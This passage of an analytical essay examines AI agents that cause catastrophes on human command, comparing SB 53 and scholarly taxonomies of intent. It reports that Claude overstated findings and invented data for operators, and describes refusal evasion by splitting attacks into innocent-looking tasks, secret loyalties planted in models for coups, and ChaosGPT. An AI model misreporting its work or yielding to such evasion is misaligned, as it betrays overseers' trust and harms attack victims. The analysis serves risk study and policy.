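The list of crimes also shrank. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered any conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law if a human did it, provided the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That could include a reckless killing short of murder. Both also covered soliciting or aiding such a crime, so an agent that told another agent to attack the grid could have qualified without attacking anything itself. SB 53 as enacted does not mention soliciting or aiding.

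The reporting rules in both earlier texts came close to testing whether an AI's action was commanded. They listed a model autonomously behaving "other than at the request of a user" among the incidents a developer might have to report. Whether the attack on Hugging Face fit that description would have depended largely on whether OpenAI's request to take a test included breaking into another company. The request did not include that if a command covers only what its words reasonably permit.

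An official of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law mostly requires reports of incidents that have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. No human was steering the agents, so human supervision did not keep the attack below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

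### Exclusions

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If a US military agency lawfully ordered an agent to black out an enemy city and left it to run unattended, the attack would not be a catastrophic risk under either law, however many casualties it caused. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the actions of a city police force or a foreign intelligence service. A developer may find it hard to tell whether an operation is excluded, because the government can keep it secret and lawyers may disagree for years about whether it was lawful.

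Legislators added this exclusion to SB 53 in the same round of amendments that narrowed the definitions. States have limited power to regulate federal operations, which may be part of the reason. The exclusion leaves some of the most powerful commanders in the world outside the definition as long as they act lawfully.

The other exclusions concern the model's contribution. Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Harm from a frontier model combined with other software does not count if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. This second rule could matter when agents pass instructions on. For example, if a frontier model writes a vague plan and a smaller model from another company turns it into an attack, the frontier model's developer could argue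 that its model did not materially contribute.

### Whether supervised attacks should count

The best defence of the gap is that criminal law already applies to the supervising human. A trader who steers an agent's attack on the grid all night has broken into it just as if she had typed every command herself. The record of her approvals is good evidence that she wanted the result, and prosecutors can charge her without SB 53. Harm caused by an unattended agent is harder to prosecute, because criminal law cannot punish the agent and the person who commanded it may have meant no harm.

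The committee gives a related reason in its September analysis. On the advice of a state working group, it concentrates on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies. The committee argues that frontier models could commit crimes in ways that earlier technologies could not, because they can operate with little or no human prompting. By contrast, a hacker who directs an AI model at every step is more like a hacker with very good software.

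But the same analysis observes that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist. A model that supplies that skill is dangerous whether or not the novice using it oversees it. SB 53 has no oversight condition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is consistent with this reasoning, and it is hard to see why an attack on a power grid should be treated differently.

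Criminal law also has a different purpose, which is to punish the trader after people have died, and the authorities have to catch her first. If the FBI is right about the Binance theft, US prosecutors are unlikely to put the thieves on trial. Even convicting the trader would not require the developer to explain how its model got into the grid.

The gap probably matters less for precautions than for reporting. A model that can black out a city by itself can almost certainly do so with human help, so a developer that guards against the unsupervised attack will often hinder the supervised one too. The exceptions are models that could do enormous damage only with a person directing them. After an attack, however, a developer that doesn't want to file a report can cite human involvement as a reason not to.

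SB 1047's rule for critical infrastructure, if restored, would cover the trader's supervised attack, and the thresholds for deaths and damage would still exclude small crimes. The rule might not cover a theft like the one from Binance, because a cryptocurrency exchange may not count as critical infrastructure. The July draft's wording, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", could cover both the attack and the theft, but developers would then have to consider every large attack in which a model might play a material part.

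## Classifications of AI disasters by human intention

California's SB 53 sorts AI disasters mainly by what the model did and whether a person supervised it. Several researchers instead classify them by what people wanted or expected. Their schemes usually separate version A of the blackout, which the trader ordered, from version D, which took her by surprise. The researchers disagree about version B, in which she knew that a blackout would come and did not mind. Some classify it as intentional, some as unintentional, and others put it in a category of its own.

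### Sorting by yes-or-no questions

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, have a category for indifference. They classify harms on the scale of a whole society by asking up to five questions about the people who created the AI technology. The method resembles fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. The questions come in this order:

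1. Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Do the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is "worse than expected".
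4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm is a case of "willful indifference".
5. Are they mainly state actors? If not, the harm is "criminal weaponization". If so, it is "state weaponization".

The first "no" answer determines how a disaster is classified, so the question about intention comes up only when one accountable group expected both a major impact and a substantial risk.

Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Most of their other examples are invented. In the example for the "bigger than expected" category, a company generates hate speech to test its filters and then accidentally leaks the collection. In the one for "worse than expected", an email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust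 one another.

In Critch and Russell's story about willful indifference, a company's automated testing system learns to attract users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can work out what the system is doing. Critch and Russell recommend interpretable AI systems, partly because these would give indifferent creators fewer chances to "look the other way". Their category can therefore include both version B and the willful blindness in version C.

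The trader did not create the technology, however. If "creators" means the model's developer, all four versions get the same label, because what the trader was thinking does not change what the developer expected. For a leading AI company, that label could well be willful indifference. Such a company expects its models to change society but does not intend to harm anyone. Some AI executives also signed a 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The label is unfair to a developer that foresees a danger and works hard to prevent it, because none of the five questions is about precautions.

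The scheme can classify the trader only if its questions are changed to be about the commander and her command instead of the creators and their technology. Did one person or organisation give the command? Did the commander expect carrying it out to have a major impact on society? Did she expect a substantial risk, did she intend harm, and was she acting for a state?

With this adjustment, and assuming a city's blackout is harm on a large enough scale, version A is criminal weaponization and version B is willful indifference. Version C depends on what the trader suspected. If she thought the agent might be endangering the grid, she was willfully indifferent. If she thought it was only breaking a minor trading rule, the blackout was bigger than expected. Version D is also bigger than expected, because a trader hoping for an ordinary week's profit does not expect to have a major impact on society.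 "Worse than expected" would apply to a grid operator who asked an agent to reorganize a whole region's power supply, hoping for a great improvement, and got a blackout.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a simpler tree that covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort events into five categories: unintentional, or involving an intent to kill by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

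The same questions apply to events much smaller than an omnicide, such as the blackout. Intent to kill is a stricter test than intent to harm, so version A meets it only if the trader wanted people to die. If she wanted the blackout but hoped everybody would be fine, the deaths count as unintentional. The deaths in the other three versions also count as unintentional, unless the agent itself intended to kill.

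Critch and Tsimerman's category of unintentional omnicide includes disasters that nobody foresaw as well as ones that involve a good deal of indifference. In their example, robots take over the economy, solar panels become a more profitable use of farmland than crops, and most people eventually starve. Nobody has the goal of killing anyone, but many accept this as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

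The two trees, both co-written by Andrew Critch, can also give different classifications when a commander plainly meant harm. Suppose the trader tells the agent to kill a business rival by cutting the power to his ventilator at home, and the power failure spreads across the city. Critch and Tsimerman would call all the deaths intentional, because a plan to kill a few people counts even if it ends up killing far more (they compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent). Under the adjusted version of Critch and Russell's tree, the trader expected no major impact on society, so the blackout is classified as bigger than expected before the question about her intention comes up.

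### Grouping by remedy

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by the kind of remedy they call for. Misuse means a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment means the system itself knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent. A mistake is a short series of outputs that causes harm when the system did not know it would and the user neither asked for the harm nor intended it. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

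Version A is misuse. Version B is harder to classify because the paper defines misuse both as intentionally *instructing* a system to take actions that cause harm and as intentionally *using* the system to cause harm. A trader who read the agent's plan, saw that it would black out the city and approved it meets the first definition, even if she wanted only the profit. Whether she meets the second depends on whether accepting a side effect counts as intending it.

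If version B is not misuse, its label depends on what the agent knew. The blackout is misalignment if the agent knew it was causing harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake if it did not know. The same is true of versions C and D. The trader's state of mind matters only in deciding whether she deliberately used the agent to do harm.

This matters for prevention because an indifferent trader could get past all the safeguards against misuse, which include training models to refuse harmful requests, watching for people who seek dangerous capabilities, and limiting the most capable models to vetted users. She asks the agent to make money on electricity contracts, and she may be a vetted customer with a clean record. A system that monitors the agent's actions has a better chance of stopping the blackout, and Shah and colleagues propose such monitoring as a defence against misalignment.

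They also advise using remedies from each relevant area when a case is mixed, so the lack of a category for indifference matters less here than it would in a scheme for deciding who is accountable. A developer that followed this advice would monitor the agent regardless of how it classified the trader's intent.

### Separate codes for who, why and when

Another approach records several facts about a risk separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) started from one such scheme, Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy asked whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. Version A falls under deliberate action after deployment. Version B has no obvious place, because the trader neither set out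 to cause a blackout nor made a mistake about it.

The repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replaced those causes with separate codes for the entity that caused the risk (human, AI or other) and for intent (intentional, unintentional or other). A third code records timing. A risk is intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", even if nobody wanted the harm, and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. Version B is therefore intentional, the opposite of its label in Critch and Tsimerman's scheme.

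The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the same number of documents and puts the total at more than 1,700 risks. Slattery and colleagues were able to code 1,480 of them for cause, with these results:

| Code | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
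| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is an intentional risk that humans cause after deployment. Versions A and B are in this category. These figures reflect what authors have written about, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure how likely or severe each risk is. One person coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

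Coders also have to decide whose expectations count. The blackout in version D is unintentional if they attribute it to the trader, but it is an intentional risk caused by AI if they attribute it to the agent and the agent planned it as a way to make money. The entity code has an "other" option for risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI systems. That option may best fit a commanded catastrophe, which takes both a command and an agent. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies what happens in practice.

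Some newer schemes keep intent as one of several factors. *Astra* (2026) uses timing, the responsible party and whether the harm is intentional or unintentional. Its example of intentional harm is state-sponsored disinformation, and its example of unintentional harm is a healthcare bot that spreads misinformation because of poor data. Neither example helps much in classifying harm caused by a commander who is indifferent to it. Ze Shen Chin's 2025 scheme for catastrophic risks describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent.

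The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* applies similar codes to real events. Its label "deliberate or expected" covers incidents in which a system behaved more or less as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. Of 100 incidents, 4 have that label, 72 are accidents and 24 are unclear. Because the label depends on the system's behaviour, it can give strange results when an agent does exactly what its commander asked. If an agent follows a standing rule to sell battery power and the sales cause a blackout that nobody expected, the event could still count as "deliberate or expected".

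By contrast, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview* tags about half of the incidents reported to the same database as intentional. The two results are hard to compare because they are based on different definitions and different sets of incidents. The larger set contains many deepfakes, frauds and scams, which are rarely accidental. According to the initiative's *incident timeline*, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

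A language model assigned the MIT tags, and it agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The larger problem is that reporting is voluntary. Scams also dominate the count, so it cannot show how often a disaster with dozens of casualties would be deliberate.

### The four blackouts compared

The table uses the adjusted version of Critch and Russell's questions and applies Critch and Tsimerman's test to an event far smaller than an omnicide. The intention it considers is the trader's. In Shah and colleagues' classification, the choice between "misalignment" and "mistake" depends on what the agent knew.

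| Scheme | A: ordered it | B: knew and did not mind | C: avoided finding out | D: had no idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization | Willful indifference | Willful indifference if she expected a serious danger, otherwise bigger than expected | Bigger than expected |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional if she wanted deaths, otherwise unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
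| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Arguably misuse, otherwise misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or mistake |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | No clear place | No clear place | By mistake, or caused by the system itself |
| Slattery and colleagues | Intentional | Intentional | Depends on what she expected | Unintentional |
| AI Incident Database | Deliberate or expected | Deliberate or expected | Unclear | Accident |

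Only Critch and Russell give indifference its own category. Slattery et al. and the AI Incident Database group expected side effects with deliberate harm, whereas Critch and Tsimerman group them with accidents. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact of version B and still give it opposite labels.

This makes statistics about intention easy to misread. Under the repository's definition, the 35% of AI risks classed as intentional can also include risks from a company that expects its product to harm people and sells it anyway. A legislator who hears the figure may picture only terrorists and fraudsters. Whether such a company is as bad as one that wants the harm is a moral question that the definition does not settle.

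Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference can include both a trader who is certain that people will die and one who thinks there is a small but serious chance of it. Criminal law would separate them, since the first acts with knowledge and the second with recklessness at most. The category is useful for identifying people who expected danger and went ahead, but it doesn't measure how much danger they expected.

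### Claims to cover every case

Critch and Russell call their tree exhaustive, and Critch and Tsimerman say the same of theirs. Any tree of yes-or-no questions is exhaustive if each question always has an answer. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

The tree is harder to apply when one of its questions has no single answer. Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's scheme for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention, and they offer diffusion of responsibility as a safeguard in case their other five types leave something out. But this type covers only cases where no single group is accountable. A trading firm is plainly one accountable group, yet one partner may want the blackout, another may expect it and not care, and a third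 may know nothing about it. The tree cannot classify the blackout until somebody decides whose intentions and knowledge count as the firm's.

Critch and Tsimerman's test works better for the divided firm, because one partner's intent to kill could be enough. But it is hard to decide when an intent to kill caused an event. In their story of unintentional omnicide, machines kill human protesters "as pests" before most of the remaining people starve. Those killings look intentional, so the story counts as unintentional only if they are incidental and starvation is the real cause of the catastrophe. The scheme also leaves out human extinction through falling birth rates, so it is exhaustive only for disasters that kill people.

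Shah and colleagues make no such claim for their four areas, which have two gaps when applied to commanded catastrophes. One appears when the developer gives the command. If an AI company's executives order their own agent to black out a city, the harm doesn't go against the developer's intent, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake or a structural risk either.

The other gap concerns standing rules. Suppose an agent following a trader's rule slowly overloads the grid's transformers for two years until they fail, without knowing it is doing damage. This is probably not a mistake, because a mistake has to be a short series of outputs and two years is too long. It is not a structural risk either, because the trader could have prevented the failure by cancelling the rule.

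Slattery and colleagues avoid such gaps by including an "other" option in every code. Their scheme can cover almost any risk, but it leaves 30% of the coded risks without a definite intent.

### One label for many people

Several people usually contribute to a commanded catastrophe, and a single label can leave out most of them. Critch and Tsimerman assign a scenario to the first category it matches, in the order of states, institutions, individuals, and AI. The label therefore omits the company when a government and a company both set out to kill people, and it omits an agent that develops its own intent to kill while carrying out a murderer's order.

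Even the classification's own example of omnicide by an institution is open to dispute. In it, a robotics company releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity, after governments have used military force against such companies. If governments intended to kill in those attacks, and that intent helped cause the catastrophe, the rule would assign the whole event to states.

Critch and Russell's tree can also obscure what individuals intended, because diffusion of responsibility is its first category. Suppose the agents of 200 traders together bring down the grid, and no single trader or firm is primarily accountable. One trader wanted the blackout, 50 expected it and did not care, and 149 had no idea it would happen. "Diffusion of responsibility" describes the event well enough, but it doesn't help in deciding what to do about the trader who wanted the blackout.

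It would be better to classify the people as well as the event. In version D, the adjusted questions could be put separately to the trader, the trading firm that deployed the agent and the company that developed the model. The trader's answers lead to "bigger than expected". But if the firm knew that the agent had tampered with grid equipment before and did not tell her, its answers could lead to "willful indifference". A single label based on the trader's ignorance would leave out the firm's indifference.

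Separate labels take more work and require evidence about each person that may not be available for months. They also make it harder to say what percentage of disasters were intentional, since one disaster could have three different answers. A database could instead report how often at least one person involved expected the harm, which would count both the trader in version B and the firm that kept quiet in version D.

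## Harm the commander wants

Most classification schemes count version A of the blackout as intended harm, because the trader wanted the blackout and ordered it. She wanted it to make the price of electricity jump, and probably had no grudge against the city. A terrorist who orders the same blackout to punish the city wants the harm for its own sake. Under criminal law, both act with purpose.

A blackout is a means the commander chose, rather than a side effect she accepted, if her plan would fail without it. If the agent carried out the plan and the lights stayed on by luck, a commander who had only accepted the blackout would be just as happy.

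The wording of an order matters less than the commander's intent. A commander who wants to cause harm has good reason to lie to the agent about the purpose of its work, so an order can look harmless even when it is meant to cause a disaster.

### Individuals, organisations and states

Critch and Tsimerman tell a fictional story about each kind of human commander, and killing serves a different purpose in each. In the story about individuals, the commanders want to kill everyone, some to avenge past genocides, some to end suffering, and some because they enjoy the power. They rehearse the attack with AI systems in simulated worlds until it works.

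In the story about an institution, the robotics company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. It causes mass death as a means of keeping its staff safe. In the story about states, leaders programme "red lines" into fleets of armed drones, which attack when a rival crosses one. Each counterattack crosses another line, and the war eventually kills almost everyone. The red lines are standing orders, and leaders who want to withdraw them find that doing so would make them look weak to their own people.

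Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers war the biggest threat of the catastrophes that human decisions could cause. He rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate, partly because people have so often used new technology destructively in wars. He thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship is less plausible, since totalitarian states are rare. His ranking is weak evidence about likelihood, because he describes his scores as initial intuitions and his work draws on a 2019 survey of researchers whose median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

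Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyberattack. States used to stand out for their skill because they could afford large teams of experts. In one case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations. The activist got into at least 14 of them and built a search engine where people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name.

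States keep other advantages. They can shelter their hackers from prosecution, order phone companies to cooperate, and hide their purpose from the people who do the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a recent, much smaller case. Russian operatives recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, to do research for a fake institute.

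The person who types an instruction to an agent may be innocent, but the harm is still intended if the state or organisation behind the instruction wants it.

### When the agent kills more people than the commander meant to

Suppose the trader orders her agent to kill one rival, and it kills 60 people. Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, the whole event counts as an intentional killing, and it would still count as one if nearly everyone on Earth had died.

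Critch and Tsimerman base this on the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In the doctrine's standard form, the law treats a gunman who aims at one person and hits another as if he had meant to shoot the person he hit. Their version is broader. They say that when one intentional murder results in mass killing as collateral damage, the law considers all of it mass murder.

The *Model Penal Code* is more restrictive. Under section 2.03, a killer's purpose still counts if the only difference is that he harmed a different person or did less harm than he planned. If he did more harm than he planned, his purpose counts only if the harm is of the same kind and not too remote or accidental to bear on his guilt. The trader's intention therefore does not automatically cover the other 59 casualties.

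AI agents make this harder because they can enlarge an attack by their own choices. If the agent cuts the power to the rival's house and the failure happens to spread across the city, the case is close to ordinary transferred intent. If the agent decides that blacking out the whole city is the surest way to kill him, the trader still has little ground to object to being held responsible. She ordered a murder, left the method open and set no limit on who else might die.

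Suppose the agent kills the rival, then classifies every other electricity trader in the country as a rival and kills them too. The later deaths result from the agent's misreading of the trader's order. They are the same kind of harm she wanted, but she didn't choose those victims or leave the choice to the agent. It seems wrong to say that she intended all the deaths, although she may still be to blame for releasing an agent that would kill.

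The broad rule has a practical advantage, because a safeguard that made the agent refuse to kill the rival would also have saved everyone else. But the label "intentional" draws attention away from the fault that turned one death into many. The same fault could turn a lawful order into a disaster. An investigator could avoid this by recording both the one death ordered and the 60 people killed.

The drone war is the hardest case for Critch and Tsimerman's rule. The leaders intend to kill enemies who cross a border, but they end up destroying their own populations too. That makes the war intentional under the rule, even though no leader in the story wanted this outcome.

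### Seizing a state

A commander can also want a catastrophe that kills hardly anyone, such as a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI systems to seize control of a country.

One argument that AI could make coups easier is that plotters would need far fewer supporters. A coup normally needs people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and arrest the opposition, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a refusal by soldiers or officials no longer stops the plotters.

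Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that are loyal to him personally and ignore the law. Someone with access to an AI system during its development could give it a secret loyalty before the army or government adopts it. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan the coup, break into computers and win over the public. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI systems assisting with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

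A secret loyalty would make it hard to see who the commander was. An army's AI agents might obey its generals for years and then carry out a hidden instruction to arrest them. Whoever planted that instruction would be the commander of the coup, just as the thieves in the Binance case, not the company, commanded the tool they took over.

Recent surveillance cases support part of the argument. One consultant used Claude to build an interception system for Mali's security authorities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the system monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards and bypassed a legal requirement for a court order. It ran on local AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which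 now produces thousands of investigations a month.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but was not changing whom governments target. In these cases, AI replaced staff who might have refused or talked to the press, and the argument about coups depends on AI being able to do that. But the governments were already in power, so the cases are not evidence that a small group can take power.

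Plotters who replaced their human supporters with AI agents would have to trust the agents completely, because few people would be left to stop the agents if they began pursuing their own aims. The plotters' opponents might also have capable agents, which is why exclusive access to such agents is important to the argument.

### What commanded attacks have done so far

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a modified version of the open-source agent Auto-GPT, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched the web for destructive weapons, failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter. The user may have meant it as a joke or a demonstration, but the order was explicit, and the agent failed because it was not capable of carrying it out.

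Agents had become much more useful to attackers by September 2025, when Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

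Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decisions on what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

The operators also deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude sometimes misled the operators, perhaps unintentionally, by overstating its findings and occasionally making up data, so they had to check its results.

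The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour, and it is weak evidence about who controlled the attack. Humans commanded the campaign throughout, because their few minutes of work included nearly all the decisions that made it an attack on those particular victims.

By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. The table gives four of its cases.

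| Commander | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | Military and diplomatic secrets, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | More than 20 organisations targeted; mailboxes and drone technology stolen |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Data to sell or use for extortion | Data on about 200 organisations taken through one software company, among other thefts |
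| A cell in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and ballistic missiles | One rocket test, which appears to have failed |
| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of armed drones that could choose human targets without approval | Tests in simulation and on real circuit boards |

None of these four cases involved a mass killing. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The company can see only what people do with its own models, and the attackers in these cases used weaker models than its best.

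Greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. This is a problem for a law like SB 53, which generally counts cyberattacks only when nobody meaningfully supervises them. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue, about catastrophic risk in general, that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observes that attackers typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate campaign to promote a supposed think tank. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

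OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, is about the Latin American operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI gave this operation a higher impact rating than any it had disrupted before. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior.

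In May 2026 Google announced that it had discovered a more dangerous plan. An attacker had a way of exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it on a wide scale. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. By November, Google was warning in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks.

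The Binance theft involved $6.3 billion, far more than in any of these cases and several times SB 53's financial threshold. But it is unclear how much the thieves needed the AI tool.

### How often agents obey harmful orders

A commander who wants to cause harm needs an agent that will cooperate. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to measure how easy it is to find one in *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents. They found several leading models surprisingly willing to carry out these tasks, but companies have since replaced those models.

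The evidence on newer models is less complete. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts toward chemical weapons and other serious crimes, but it gave no figure for how often this happened.

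In one case of real misuse, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten requests when an Iranian attacker openly asked for help with malicious work. Claude refused less consistently when the attacker split the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. The rate covers a single attacker and may not apply to others or to newer models.

Even a 90% refusal rate offers limited protection against a commander who keeps trying. If every request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten requests would give him about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real requests are not independent, because a model may refuse the same idea every time. The developer may also ban the account before the tenth attempt, and a plan that needs several separate answers would be harder to complete. But a refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure how often a determined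 commander gets what he wants.

Commanders also change their orders or switch agents when an agent refuses. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operative attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A platform serving virologists, some of them linked to military institutions, automatically sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

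### Whether the AI made a difference

An agent can carry out an attack that would have happened in much the same way without it. If the trader's brother works at the grid's control centre and would have blacked out the city for her if the agent had not, the agent still caused the blackout. It is still a commanded catastrophe, although keeping the agent from her would not have saved anyone.

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. To estimate uplift, an investigator has to consider what the commander would probably have done without AI, given his own skills, money and helpers.

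The calculation can include attacks that fail. Suppose the trader had a 2% chance of blacking out the city by herself and the agent raised it to 40%. If a successful attack would kill or injure 60 people, the expected number of casualties rises from 1.2 to 24. The agent made the city much less safe even if the engineers prevented the blackout. Despite its orders, ChaosGPT made almost no difference by this measure, because the chance of success stayed close to zero.

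The answer also depends on the resources the commander already has. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into the same handful of organisations in 2025 by hiring more hackers. For such a group, an agent may help mainly by attacking more targets at once. An activist working alone might never have managed a campaign against 42 organisations without an agent. The Yemeni cell used agents in place of software engineers, but its rocket test appears to have failed, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

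Cheap AI labour can also lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Anthropic argues that AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that used to be too much trouble. The methods are often old, so an investigator who compares only methods will miss that many of these victims would probably not have been attacked without AI.

Finally, the investigator has to decide whether "without AI" means without any AI system or only without the one the commander used. If Claude refuses a request and another company's model fulfils it, Claude's refusal makes little difference to the victims, even though AI as a whole may have made the attack possible. A developer may therefore be able to show that its model added almost nothing, since the commander could have used a rival's. If every developer can show this, comparing one model with another will make it seem that none of them mattered. To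 find out what AI contributed, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if no such models existed.

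## Harm the commander foresees and accepts

A commander can accept a disaster without wanting it, because it comes with something she does want. Grace gives the example of Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years if people keep buying them. He probably buys one anyway, just as businesses run petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future.

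In Grace's story, the systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses successful. She thinks all three usual labels fit. It looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly preferred this outcome to a long human future in which his business did less well. It looks like misalignment, because the strange values that won were the AI systems' own. It may also have been an accident by the developers or legislators who left the decision to Bob. The outcome needed both Bob's choice and the systems' values, so Grace sees little sense in attributing it to only one of them. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

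One commenter defended the labels as useful even when a case falls into several of them, because solving either misalignment or misuse would make the story end well. Another doubted that solving misalignment would be enough. An AI system that reliably did what Bob wanted would still help his business, so he would be even more likely to buy it. A third replied that such a system would hand its resources back to Bob, and the future would not be worthless.

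The defence works less well for version B of the blackout, which the trader foresaw and did not mind. Preventing misuse would stop it if "misuse" includes harm that a user merely accepts. But an agent that did exactly what the trader wanted would go ahead, because she foresaw the blackout and still approved the plan. Better alignment would help only if the agent also gave weight to the people who would lose their electricity.

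### Accident, misuse and recklessness

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, which excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to cause it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He writes that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He expects most of the danger to be "structural", like climate change, with incentives pushing many people towards less caution. *alignment is not all you need*, a later post, similarly warns that sorting threats into misuse and misalignment can hide coordination problems.

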